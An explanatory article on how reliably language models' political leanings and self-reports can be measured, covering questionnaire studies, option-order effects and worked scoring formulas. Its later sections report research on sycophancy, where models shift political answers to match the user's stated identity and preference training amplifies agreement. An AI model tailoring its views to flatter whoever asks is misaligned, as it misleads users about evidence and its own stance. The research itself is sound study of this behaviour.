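# How far language models can be trusted to judge political questions and their own neutrality

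## What chatbots are asked about politics and about themselves

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with one. People use chatbots for recipes, tax forms and computer code, and sometimes for politics. A user might ask "Should the minimum wage rise?", "Are you politically biased?", or "Which of these two economists should I believe on tariffs?" The chatbot will usually answer each question with a few fluent paragraphs, and the answers will look much alike, but they would have to be checked in quite different ways.

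The minimum-wage question calls for a stance. One reply shows only what the model wrote on one occasion. Finding out whether it has a political lean (a systematic tendency of its answers towards one side, relative to a stated reference point) means rewording the question, asking the opposite, and looking at tasks where the minimum wage is only part of the background. The question about bias calls for a self-report, which is a model's own description of its views, biases or likely behaviour. The evidence for or against that description is how the model handles other people's political requests. The question about the economists calls for a judgement about the world, so the relevant evidence is what happened to prices and imports under tariffs, and who ended up paying. A model could pick the economist with the better case despite a strong political lean, or the wrong one despite treating both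 with perfect courtesy.

About half of US adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Fewer use them for politics. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026. Twenty-one percent had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide who to vote for. Labow describes these users as few, but one adult in five is a large audience for a source whose leanings are hard to see. The figures also include people who only planned to use AI in these ways.

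Records of actual conversations suggest that most people who ask chatbots about politics want help more than opinions. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated a view. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, put the political share at only about half a percent, using data on US conversations in April and May 2026 released by Claude's developer, Anthropic. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since Zu counts a question about a benefits form as political, while the Claude figure covers conversations mainly about politics and public records. Nearly half of the political requests to Claude ended in an explanation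 and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks because a voter who asks for an explanation of a ballot measure may well vote based on it, and slant is harder to notice in an explanation than in a recommendation. Before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were also recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

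### How a model comes to answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can affect its political answers. In pre-training, an algorithm processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of an angry blog post about immigration, it will tend to continue the post in the same angry tone.

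Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then trains it to give preferred responses. One common method uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply marked as better, and makes the better reply more probable and the other less probable. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

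Developers decide what counts as a good answer, and some have published what they decided about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has trained its models towards since early 2024. The traits are written in the first person, and in one the speaker tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude be even-handed by default and not volunteer political opinions.

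It is hard to establish how much of a model's politics comes from the raw text and how much from these later choices, because the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore studied three small open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They sampled the training documents and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents had a clear lean. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The post-training data, available only for OLMo 3, contained less political content but leaned further left, by about 6.3 to one in the example dialogues and 4.5 to one in the preference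 pairs.

The researchers then compared the documents with the models' own answers on eight policy issues. Where the documents favoured a policy, the models tended to favour it too, with an average correlation of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. The pattern already appeared in OLMo 3's base model, before any post-training. Ceron and colleagues call this an association and not a cause. The pre-training collections were also so similar in their stances (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably have correlated almost as strongly with a collection it had never trained on. The training text is therefore a plausible source of a lean, but the study doesn't show how far different training text would have shifted the answers.

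After training, a model can be given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic also includes its rules on political even-handedness in Claude's system prompt, and reports that the prompt can substantially change Claude's responses but is not foolproof. Businesses that build products on Claude can write their own system prompts to make it reflect their perspective, within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's arrangement is broadly similar. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The answer to "What does ChatGPT think about the minimum wage?" therefore depends on the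 version of the model, the product it is used in and the instructions it has been given.

The last influence on a reply is chance. For every token, the model computes a probability for each candidate, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely candidates. An early pick can matter a good deal, because the model generates everything after it to fit. A reply that happens to begin with "Yes" will go on to argue for yes. A screenshot of a chatbot endorsing a higher minimum wage shows only one possible reply, and the same request a minute later might have produced a list of pros and cons. Chance also affects formal tests. Anthropic warns that each run of its political-bias evaluation generates new responses, and that results may vary between runs by somewhat more than the published margins of error.

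A chatbot generates its reply to "Are you politically biased?" the same way it generates answers about politics, token by token, with the same training and system prompt.

### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help in judging these replies. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Weighing an object of known weight would reveal the error, but repeating the same measurement would not.

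Suppose a model replies "I am neutral" all hundred times it is asked, whether the user is polite or rude. As a self-report, this is about as reliable as a measurement can be, because it never varies. But the last ninety-nine replies add almost nothing to the first as evidence that the model *is* neutral, since the developer training it to talk that way could explain them all. If the training rewards replies that fit a first-person description of fairness, the model may learn to act on the description, to recite it, or some of both, and it would give the same reply in each case.

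A model's report of its own leanings would be introspection if it rested on access to the model's workings that an outside observer lacks. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can introspect. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may be more uncertain than humans are about whether its introspective reports match what is going on inside it.

Checking a model's neutrality is harder than checking a scale, because there is no standard neutral answer to serve as the standard kilogram does. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that studies often compare models with the zero point of a political test or with the spread of public opinion, though nobody has argued that either is neutral. So a critic who says a model's claim to be neutral is false also has to say what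 standard the model fails. For instance, it might write a strong speech for a higher minimum wage and a weak one against it.

A model's answers can also be unreliable, changing when the same question is repeated. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage in 55 replies out of 100 and opposes it in 45. No single reply shows where the model stands, and a journalist who asks once will print an answer that could almost as easily have been the opposite. The tally of all 100 replies may fairly measure the model's tendency under that wording, but other wordings need to be tested separately.

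### Stated positions, consistent positions and neutrality

A model's stated position is the answer it gives when asked directly for its view, so one question is enough to obtain it. A consistent position stays the same across wordings, answer formats, languages, questioners and tasks, so establishing one takes a great many questions, as the method of Ceron and colleagues illustrates.

They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match a person's policy answers to those of parties or candidates. One statement concerned free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. Each statement came in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the meaning reversed. Combining these with twelve ways of phrasing the instructions gave 72 prompts per statement, and the researchers ran every prompt 30 times to average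 out the luck of the draw. That makes 2,160 answers for a single statement. They then computed a score for each policy:

stance = (1/n) × Σ aⱼrⱼ

Here n is the number of statements that bear on the policy, and rⱼ is the model's response to statement j, from −1 for steady disagreement to 1 for steady agreement. The value of aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. Suppose the policy is a larger welfare state and there are two statements, one for free childcare (a = 1) and one for cutting benefits (a = −1). A model that always agrees with the first and always disagrees with the second scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1, a firm position in favour of the policy.

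Ceron and colleagues read a score near zero as wavering between agreement and disagreement, but it can also come from definite views that cancel out. A model that answers both statements at random scores zero, and so does one that always backs the childcare and always backs the cuts, since (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The zero doesn't show that either model is neutral. Even a score of 1 is limited evidence of a consistent position, because each of the 2,160 answers is a reaction to a short statement in English. These answers don't show how the same model responds in Polish, or when a user wants a speech written.

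Political neutrality means not favouring a side on a contested question, but definitions differ, and the same answer can be neutral under one and not under another. Under all of them, neutrality is different from having no stated position or no consistent one. A chatbot can decline to give a view on the minimum wage and then, on request, write a better essay for one side than for the other. Another might agree with whatever each user appears to believe. Its answers would show no consistent position and might balance out across many users, but it would be taking a side in each conversation.

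### Questions of fact and questions of value

A model can take a consistent position and still be neutral if the question has a checkable answer. States United's *AI and Elections* gives examples of what Americans now ask AI platforms, such as how to register to vote, when the primary is, and where to find their polling place. An election office can confirm or correct each answer. A model that gives the same correct primary date every time is accurate, and presenting two perspectives on the date would not help the voter. Stray and colleagues distinguish factual questions, such as whether climate change is occurring, from questions that depend on values, such as whether one favours carbon taxes, where people who agree on every fact can still disagree.

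Developers' rules for political answers rely on a distinction between settled and contested questions. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude for factual accuracy on sensitive topics, and for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The rule is sensible, but to apply it the model must first judge whether a consensus exists, and political opponents often disagree about that. One reader may therefore see a two-sided answer as an honest account of the evidence, while another sees a refusal to admit that the evidence is conclusive.

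Many political questions are partly empirical and partly about values. The answer to "Should the minimum wage rise?" depends on how many workers would lose jobs or hours at a given level, in a given place, and how much the others would gain. Economists study these effects and do not all agree. The answer also depends on how to weigh a raise for many people against a lost job for a few, which no study can settle. A reply can describe the studies accurately and still favour a side in that weighing. It can also favour a side through which studies it mentions, which is much harder to notice than an open "yes".

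The two economists may likewise disagree about facts or about values. If one thinks foreign exporters pay most of a tariff and the other thinks domestic buyers do, a chatbot can consult data on import prices, and it makes sense to ask which economist to believe. If they agree on who pays but disagree about whether keeping a steel town alive is worth higher car prices, neither has made a factual error. A chatbot that still names a winner is treating a question about values as one about expertise.

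## Questionnaires with fixed answers

The easiest way to put many political questions to a model is to use a test written for people. Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz of 62 one-sentence propositions about the economy, the nation, society, religion and sex. The propositions include "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". For each one, the respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then plots the result as a point on a chart. The horizontal axis runs from economic left to economic right and the vertical axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both from −10 to 10.

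To test a model, a researcher builds a prompt around each proposition. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical template. It introduces the task as a standardized political survey for academic research, lists the permitted answers with letter codes, and requires a single code with no explanation. A script inserts the propositions one at a time, collects the codes and submits them to the test's scoring page, which returns two numbers. The scoring formula is proprietary, but the direction of most items is easy to guess. For example, agreeing that good parents sometimes have to spank their children moves the score towards the authoritarian end, while agreeing that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime moves it towards the libertarian end.

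This format is a forced choice, because the model must pick one of the listed answers. Researchers don't have to interpret essays, but the format also rules out much of what a chatbot would write without that restriction, such as a case for each side.

Studies of this kind began to appear within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", and Fabio Motoki's group and David Rozado soon published similar findings. Barmettler (2026) reports in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that later researchers replicated the left-of-centre result on questionnaires across dozens of models and many countries.

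Claims in 2023 about the politics of "AI" were based mostly on tests of one company's product. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies up to February 2024 that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Only five tested any other model, and only three included models with openly available weights.

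Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to force a choice. One said this gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases", although the prompt ordered it to pick one of four options. Eight did not report settings such as temperature, and six of those very likely asked each question only once with randomness on. Only three checked whether their results held when they did more than repeat the same test. Hartmann's group found that GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart across five versions of the test, but looked much more centrist when the propositions were negated. Motoki's group shuffled the order of the propositions 100 times and got substantially different results from run to run.

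### Removing the constraints one at a time

Röttger and colleagues then ran their own experiments in January 2024 on ten models, all long since superseded: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to zero, so random token sampling could not explain the differences they found.

They first showed the models each proposition and the four options without telling them to choose one, and most models did not. Zephyr, both GPT-4 versions and one GPT-3.5 version gave no valid answer to any of the 62 propositions, and the other GPT-3.5 version gave only one. The mid-sized Llama 2 gave valid answers to 45.2% of the propositions, and even the most compliant model, the older Mistral, did so for only 75.8%. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not hold an opinion,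 but only six were outright refusals. In 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in 22 for one side. So the early studies had reported positions for GPT-3.5 that it almost never took unless it was told to choose.

The wording of the demand mattered too. Röttger and colleagues tried four versions, from an instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. The GPT-3.5 models complied at least 80.6% of the time, and the older Mistral complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped cooperating once the prompt mentioned dire consequences. Differences between models on this test may therefore reflect how they respond to pressure.

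The researchers next tested paraphrases on the two most compliant models, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5. They changed only the opening question, using ten variants such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) when the wording changed from "perspective" to "perceive". Each shift is about three points long, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass's own 2020 chart. This comparison reflects badly on the models, but also on the Compass, since a test with axes twenty points long ought to put Biden and Trump further apart.

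Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter across all ten wordings, though their coordinates changed. Their individual answers were less consistent. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts but disagreed when asked for its view.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote their own responses, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition, instead of choosing from a list of options. The prompts still required a clear stance. GPT-4 graded the responses and matched human labels on 99 to 100% of a sample. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model made the opposite shift on any proposition.

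Röttger and colleagues describe the overall change as a move towards right-leaning libertarian answers. About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic propositions, and 70% of Mistral's, went from left to right. But if every change is from "agree" to "disagree", an answer can only move right on a proposition where agreeing was the left-wing answer. The percentages may therefore reflect how the test's makers worded their propositions. A general tendency to agree with short statements, or to write essays against them, would produce the same pattern without any change of ideology.

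### What newer models still get wrong

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that better-trained models would be steadier, and in some respects they are. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) had already found that larger models were more reliable across rewordings. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models on motions put to the Dutch and Norwegian parliaments. Paraphrases flipped some votes by smaller models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly stable, and the study's broader picture of each model's politics held across wordings. The GPT-3.5 family had done badly on the Compass, which suggests that instability depends partly on what the researcher asks about. A specific motion may be less open to interpretation than a slogan about freedom and markets.

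Small models can still look moderate because their answers barely depend on the content of the propositions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and examined their individual answers as well as their final positions on the chart. It measured whether each model's answers consistently pointed in one political direction, with 0.50 as chance. On the economic axis, the smallest Gemma model scored about 0.50 and the largest 0.71. The smallest landed near the centre of the chart because it was largely insensitive to what the propositions said.

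Refusals also persist. Barmettler asked nine leading models of early 2026 to vote yes or no on real Swiss referendums, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main condition, despite an instruction to answer with one word. Researchers running a forced-choice study have to either leave such a model out or find a way to make it answer and then explain what the answer means.

Models' multiple-choice answers also still differ from their open-ended ones, but the difference needs careful interpretation. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended responses to politicians' social media posts. Two annotators reviewed 30 cases in which the methods disagreed, making 90 assessments in all. They found three errors by the grader and 22 replies that agreed or disagreed only weakly. Some replies had also addressed the person in a post instead of the action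 it discussed. If a model supports a policy but opposes the minister who announced it, a single "stance" label makes its answers look contradictory. Some of the reversals that Röttger and colleagues counted might look milder if checked the same way, though their prompts did demand a clear position.

The order of the options also affects models' answers. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) had models choose between pairs of Chilean policy proposals, then swapped the order of each pair. In one condition, Qwen3-32B scored 0.689 for stability, meaning that roughly three in ten choices changed with the order.

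### How a preference for the first option can look like an opinion

The order of the options can make a model appear to hold a political view. In an invented example, a researcher asks Model A 100 times whether a country should keep its nuclear power stations or close them, listing "keep" first. The model answers "keep" 80 times, which looks like a firm view. The researcher then lists "close" first and asks another 100 times. The model answers "close" 80 times and "keep" only 20. It picked the first option 80 times out of 100 in both orders, so its answers reflected the order of the options, not a view on nuclear power. A thousand more runs in the original order would only have made the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

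Let p₁ be the share of "keep" answers when "keep" comes first, and p₂ the share when it comes second. Two simple sums separate the opinion from the habit:

lean towards keeping = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 0.5

order effect = (p₁ − p₂)/2

| Invented model | "Keep" when listed first | "Keep" when listed second | Lean towards keeping | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

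Model B also picks an option more often when it comes first, but it favours keeping the power stations whichever option comes first. The two models would have looked much the same if the options had appeared only in their original order.

Yes-or-no questions need to be reversed in more than one way. A model that answers "yes" to both "Do you approve of this?" and "Do you oppose this?" might have a habit of writing "yes" or of picking the first option, which is usually "yes". Huang (2026) therefore independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels, giving up to eight versions of each item. In ten frontier models answering moral dilemmas, the largest biases towards "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from these surface features.

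### Narrow questions asked both ways

Most Political Compass propositions use phrases associated with a political camp, so a model can answer them from that association. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) makes this harder. Its HARDCHOICES dataset, from July 2026, consists of narrow policy disputes on which members of the same camp often disagree, and in which each option is normal practice somewhere. For example, Germany and New Zealand have legalised and regulated sex work, while Sweden punishes the buyers. France runs nuclear power stations, while Germany has shut its own.

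Each question puts two opposing stances at the ends of a five-point Likert scale, which runs from strong support for one to strong support for the other. A respondent can't endorse both, and the midpoint means indifference. Since neither stance naturally comes first, Nikolaev presents the pair in both orders. A consistent model that answers 2 in one order should answer 4 in the other. If it answers 2 both times on a question about keeping or closing power stations, it has leaned towards keeping them and then towards closing them. Reversing the second score and averaging the two would hide this contradiction, so a researcher has to check the pairs first.

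Every question offered a midpoint that a model without a settled position could have picked, but both large and small models usually picked a side, and their answers were often incoherent. For a user who wants advice on one of these disputes, a confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same answer with the options swapped. A left-leaning score on a broad test would not help predict the answer either, because people on the left disagree with each other about such questions.

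Where the models did take stances, they agreed remarkably closely. Reversing the order of the options helps to rule out a shared preference for the first option as the cause, since models with only that preference would contradict themselves and drop out. Shared training text is a more likely explanation. The collections that Ceron and colleagues examined had nearly identical political stances, and developers also post-train their models towards similar ideas of a good answer. Counting only consistent answers may also increase the measured agreement, because models are most likely to be consistent on issues where the written record leans clearly one way, and they would also agree on those issues.

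The pattern extends beyond HARDCHOICES. Barmettler found that 19 leading models from different families had an average agreement score of 92.3% on a Swiss election questionnaire, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. A second chatbot's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If five models recommend the same nuclear policy, they may be repeating what they all learned from much the same text.

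### Steady rankings and arbitrary zeros

The best case for questionnaires comes from Sakhawat and colleagues. They gave 26 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, three political tests ten times each: the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values. Scores changed little between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the same economic score on the Compass all ten times. Of the 26 models, 25 landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The researchers then took seven models and varied the opening question, using the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues. The model accounted for 96.9% of the variance in the Compass's economic scores, and the wording for about 0.5%. In the main results for all three tests, the model accounted for at least 90% and the wording for less than 2%. Barmettler cites these figures as evidence that comparisons between models are robust.

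Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and 96.9% is the share of the total variance that lies between models. A single unusual model can inflate this share, but it stays at about 97% when recalculated without the one outlier, Grok 4.1 Fast, from the published averages and standard deviations. Grok scored 3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six models ranged from −2.5 to −6.3, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance between models. The share remains high without Grok because changing the wording typically moved a model by less than half a point.

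The same ten wordings moved GPT-3.5 by three points in 2024 but had little effect on these models, probably in part because the models are newer. Each wording also added only one line to a long set of fixed instructions, which described the task, listed the answer codes and banned explanations. The prompt presented every question as academic research, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) treats the questioner's apparent identity as a source of bias in its own right. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that phrasing could significantly change scores on both the Compass and 8Values, while settings such as temperature had minimal effect.

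A share of variance also depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. *Clash of Languages* (2026) varied the model, the topic and the prompting language. Language-related terms made up 62% of the systematic variance and model-related terms 12%. Sakhawat and colleagues had good evidence that ten similar English questions give similar results. But they did not vary the answer format in that experiment, so the figure of over 90% can't show whether the format shifts every model's answers in the same direction.

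Such a push would not change the rankings. Suppose three models score −6, −4 and −1 under one format, and another format adds two points to each score, giving −4, −2 and 1. The order, the gaps and the share of variance between models stay the same, but the last model moves from left of centre to right of centre. A researcher needs only the order to say which model is further left, but also needs a zero that represents the political centre to say that a model is left-wing.

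The tests that Sakhawat and colleagues used place zero at different points in this way. In the table, negative scores mean left on the economic axes and libertarian on the other two.

| Model | Economic, Political Compass | Economic, SapplyValues | Social, Political Compass | Authority, SapplyValues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 | −3.70 | −7.79 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −2.00 | −6.07 | 1.67 |
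| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.62 | −1.70 | −5.51 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | −5.81 | −4.43 |

Grok 4 was the furthest right of all 26 models on both tests' economic axes, but it scored slightly left of centre on one and right of centre on the other. Across the whole group, the two economic scores had a correlation of 0.91, which strongly supports using either test to compare models on economics.

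On the other pair of axes, the two tests don't even rank the models similarly. The Compass places 25 of the 26 models on the libertarian side, while SapplyValues places 21 of them on the authoritarian side, mostly by a small margin. The correlation between the two scores is 0.03, so a model's position on one is practically useless for predicting its position on the other. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the Compass's social axis tracks cultural progressivism much better, with a correlation of 0.72. This is plausible because many of its questions concern sex, religion and bringing up children. A model can accept sex outside marriage and still favour a powerful state, and the Compass will label it libertarian. Its score may be reliable, hardly changing from run to run, without being a valid measure of its views on state power.

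Researchers can instead measure a model's position against those of real people, rather than against the website's zero. Barmettler compared the models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament who had answered the same questionnaire, so "left" meant left of the average member. The models clustered to the left of that average, but a model's position relative to it did not predict which parties the model sided with on referendums.

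## How answers change with who seems to be asking

A researcher who gives a model a political questionnaire usually doesn't say who is asking. Pollsters have long known that people adjust their answers to what they think the interviewer is like, which survey researchers call interviewer effects. In American election surveys, for example, the interviewer's race affected what Black respondents said about race.

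Language models similarly tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe or want, which is called sycophancy. It is easy to spot on factual questions, where a model may abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Many political questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to ask the same question several times, changing only who seems to be asking, and compare the replies. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes early tests of this kind, in which Google's PaLM models were asked for opinions on politics and other subjects. Larger models were more sycophantic, and training on examples of following instructions also increased sycophancy.

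### Training on human approval

The usual explanation is that people like to be agreed with, so the human judgements that developers use in post-training reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing judgements of this sort and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can amplify such a preference. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The developer first builds a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given reply, and then trains the chatbot towards high-scoring replies without letting it move too far from where it started. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward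 and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all disagreeing replies another, this becomes:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

If the model agrees with the user half the time and β times the gap equals 1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 2.7, so the model agrees 73% of the time. The same pressure would raise a 1% agreement rate to less than 3%. It therefore has far more effect on questions where the model's answers were already split, as they often are on narrow policy disputes.

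A language model can learn to agree with whoever is asking, even from politically balanced data, if raters reward agreement with conservative and progressive users alike.

It is less clear how much human approval contributes to the problem. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement above correction on only roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a mistaken belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right.

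In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked the model which of two stances it supported on politics, philosophy or language research. The base models sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to between 80 and 92%. Preference training then added seven points in one model, two in another and nothing in the third. Human approval is probably one of several sources of this tendency to agree with the user. A base model may do so because text that follows a statement of someone's views often shares them.

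### One questionnaire, several askers

If models adjust their answers to the user, a political test may partly measure the model's impression of the tester. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel examined this possibility in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of survey respondents. For the panel questions, they also had the answers that real Democrats and Republicans gave between 2017 and 2021.

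In the first round, the models received the questions with no introduction. For the second, Törnberg and Schimmel kept both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties, and asked everything under six conditions. One condition again had no introduction, and the other five opened with a sentence that stated the asker's identity, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

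To decide whether a model answered more like Democrats or like Republicans, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. Take an invented question with four ordered options. Democrats choose them in shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, Republicans in shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first step is to add up the shares from left to right:

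| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Dividing their sum by the three steps on the scale gives a distance of about 0.07. The gaps between the model and the Republicans are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which give a distance of 0.40, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question. The measure takes the order of the options into account, so answering "strongly agree" instead of "agree" adds less to the distance than answering "strongly disagree" instead of "agree".

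The results for the 500 partisan questions were striking:

| Stated asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction brought every model's share below half, and the shares for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 14 or 15%. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. An introduction from a university researcher studying AI changed the share by no more than five percentage points in any model.

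A model might also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in that role. "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", which names a conservative think tank, is much harder to read that way. This introduction also moved answers to the right, though by less than the first. Role-playing probably explains some of the main result, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

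### Less room to move left

The conservative introduction had a much larger effect than the progressive one. Using the Wasserstein measure, Törnberg and Schimmel found an average shift of 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left, or about eight to one. Their explanation is that models already answer an unidentified asker as if that person wanted left-leaning answers, so an introduction from a progressive adds little new information.

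A ceiling effect would produce the same asymmetry without any assumption about an imagined asker. A model that is closer to Democrats on 74% of the questions can raise that share by at most 26 points but lower it by up to 74. Based on the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive introduction moved the models about 58% of the distance available to the left, and the conservative one moved them about 61% of the distance available to the right, so the two had about equal effects relative to the room they had. If the models had already been answering an unidentified asker as they would a progressive, the progressive introduction should have had very little effect even where there was room.

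The way the researchers calculated the ratio exaggerates the difference further. They measured a leftward shift by how much closer the model moved to Democrats, and a rightward shift by how much closer it moved to Republicans. In the main experiment each model answered each question once, so its whole share went to a single option. In the invented example, a model is 0.27 from the Democrats whether it picks option 1 or option 2, so a step left from option 2 to option 1 counts as zero. A step right from option 2 to option 3 reduces the distance from Republicans from 0.47 to 0.27, so it counts as 0.20. The two distances from Democrats are exactly equal only because half the Democrats chose option 1, but a model that already answers like a typical Democrat can never get much closer.

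Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that leaned furthest left at baseline shifted furthest right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80), which they take as a sign of accommodation. Part of this correlation is built in, because the baseline score is also used to calculate the shift. Even if the baseline and final scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the baseline and the shift would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.98.

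Comparing the starting scores with the ending scores is fairer, because the two share no common term. The paper's supplement gives both for the 30 most partisan questions. The models closest to Democrats at the start tended to end up furthest from them under the conservative introduction, with a correlation of about 0.55. Without GPT-5, the correlation drops to about 0.2, which is too weak to support a theory.

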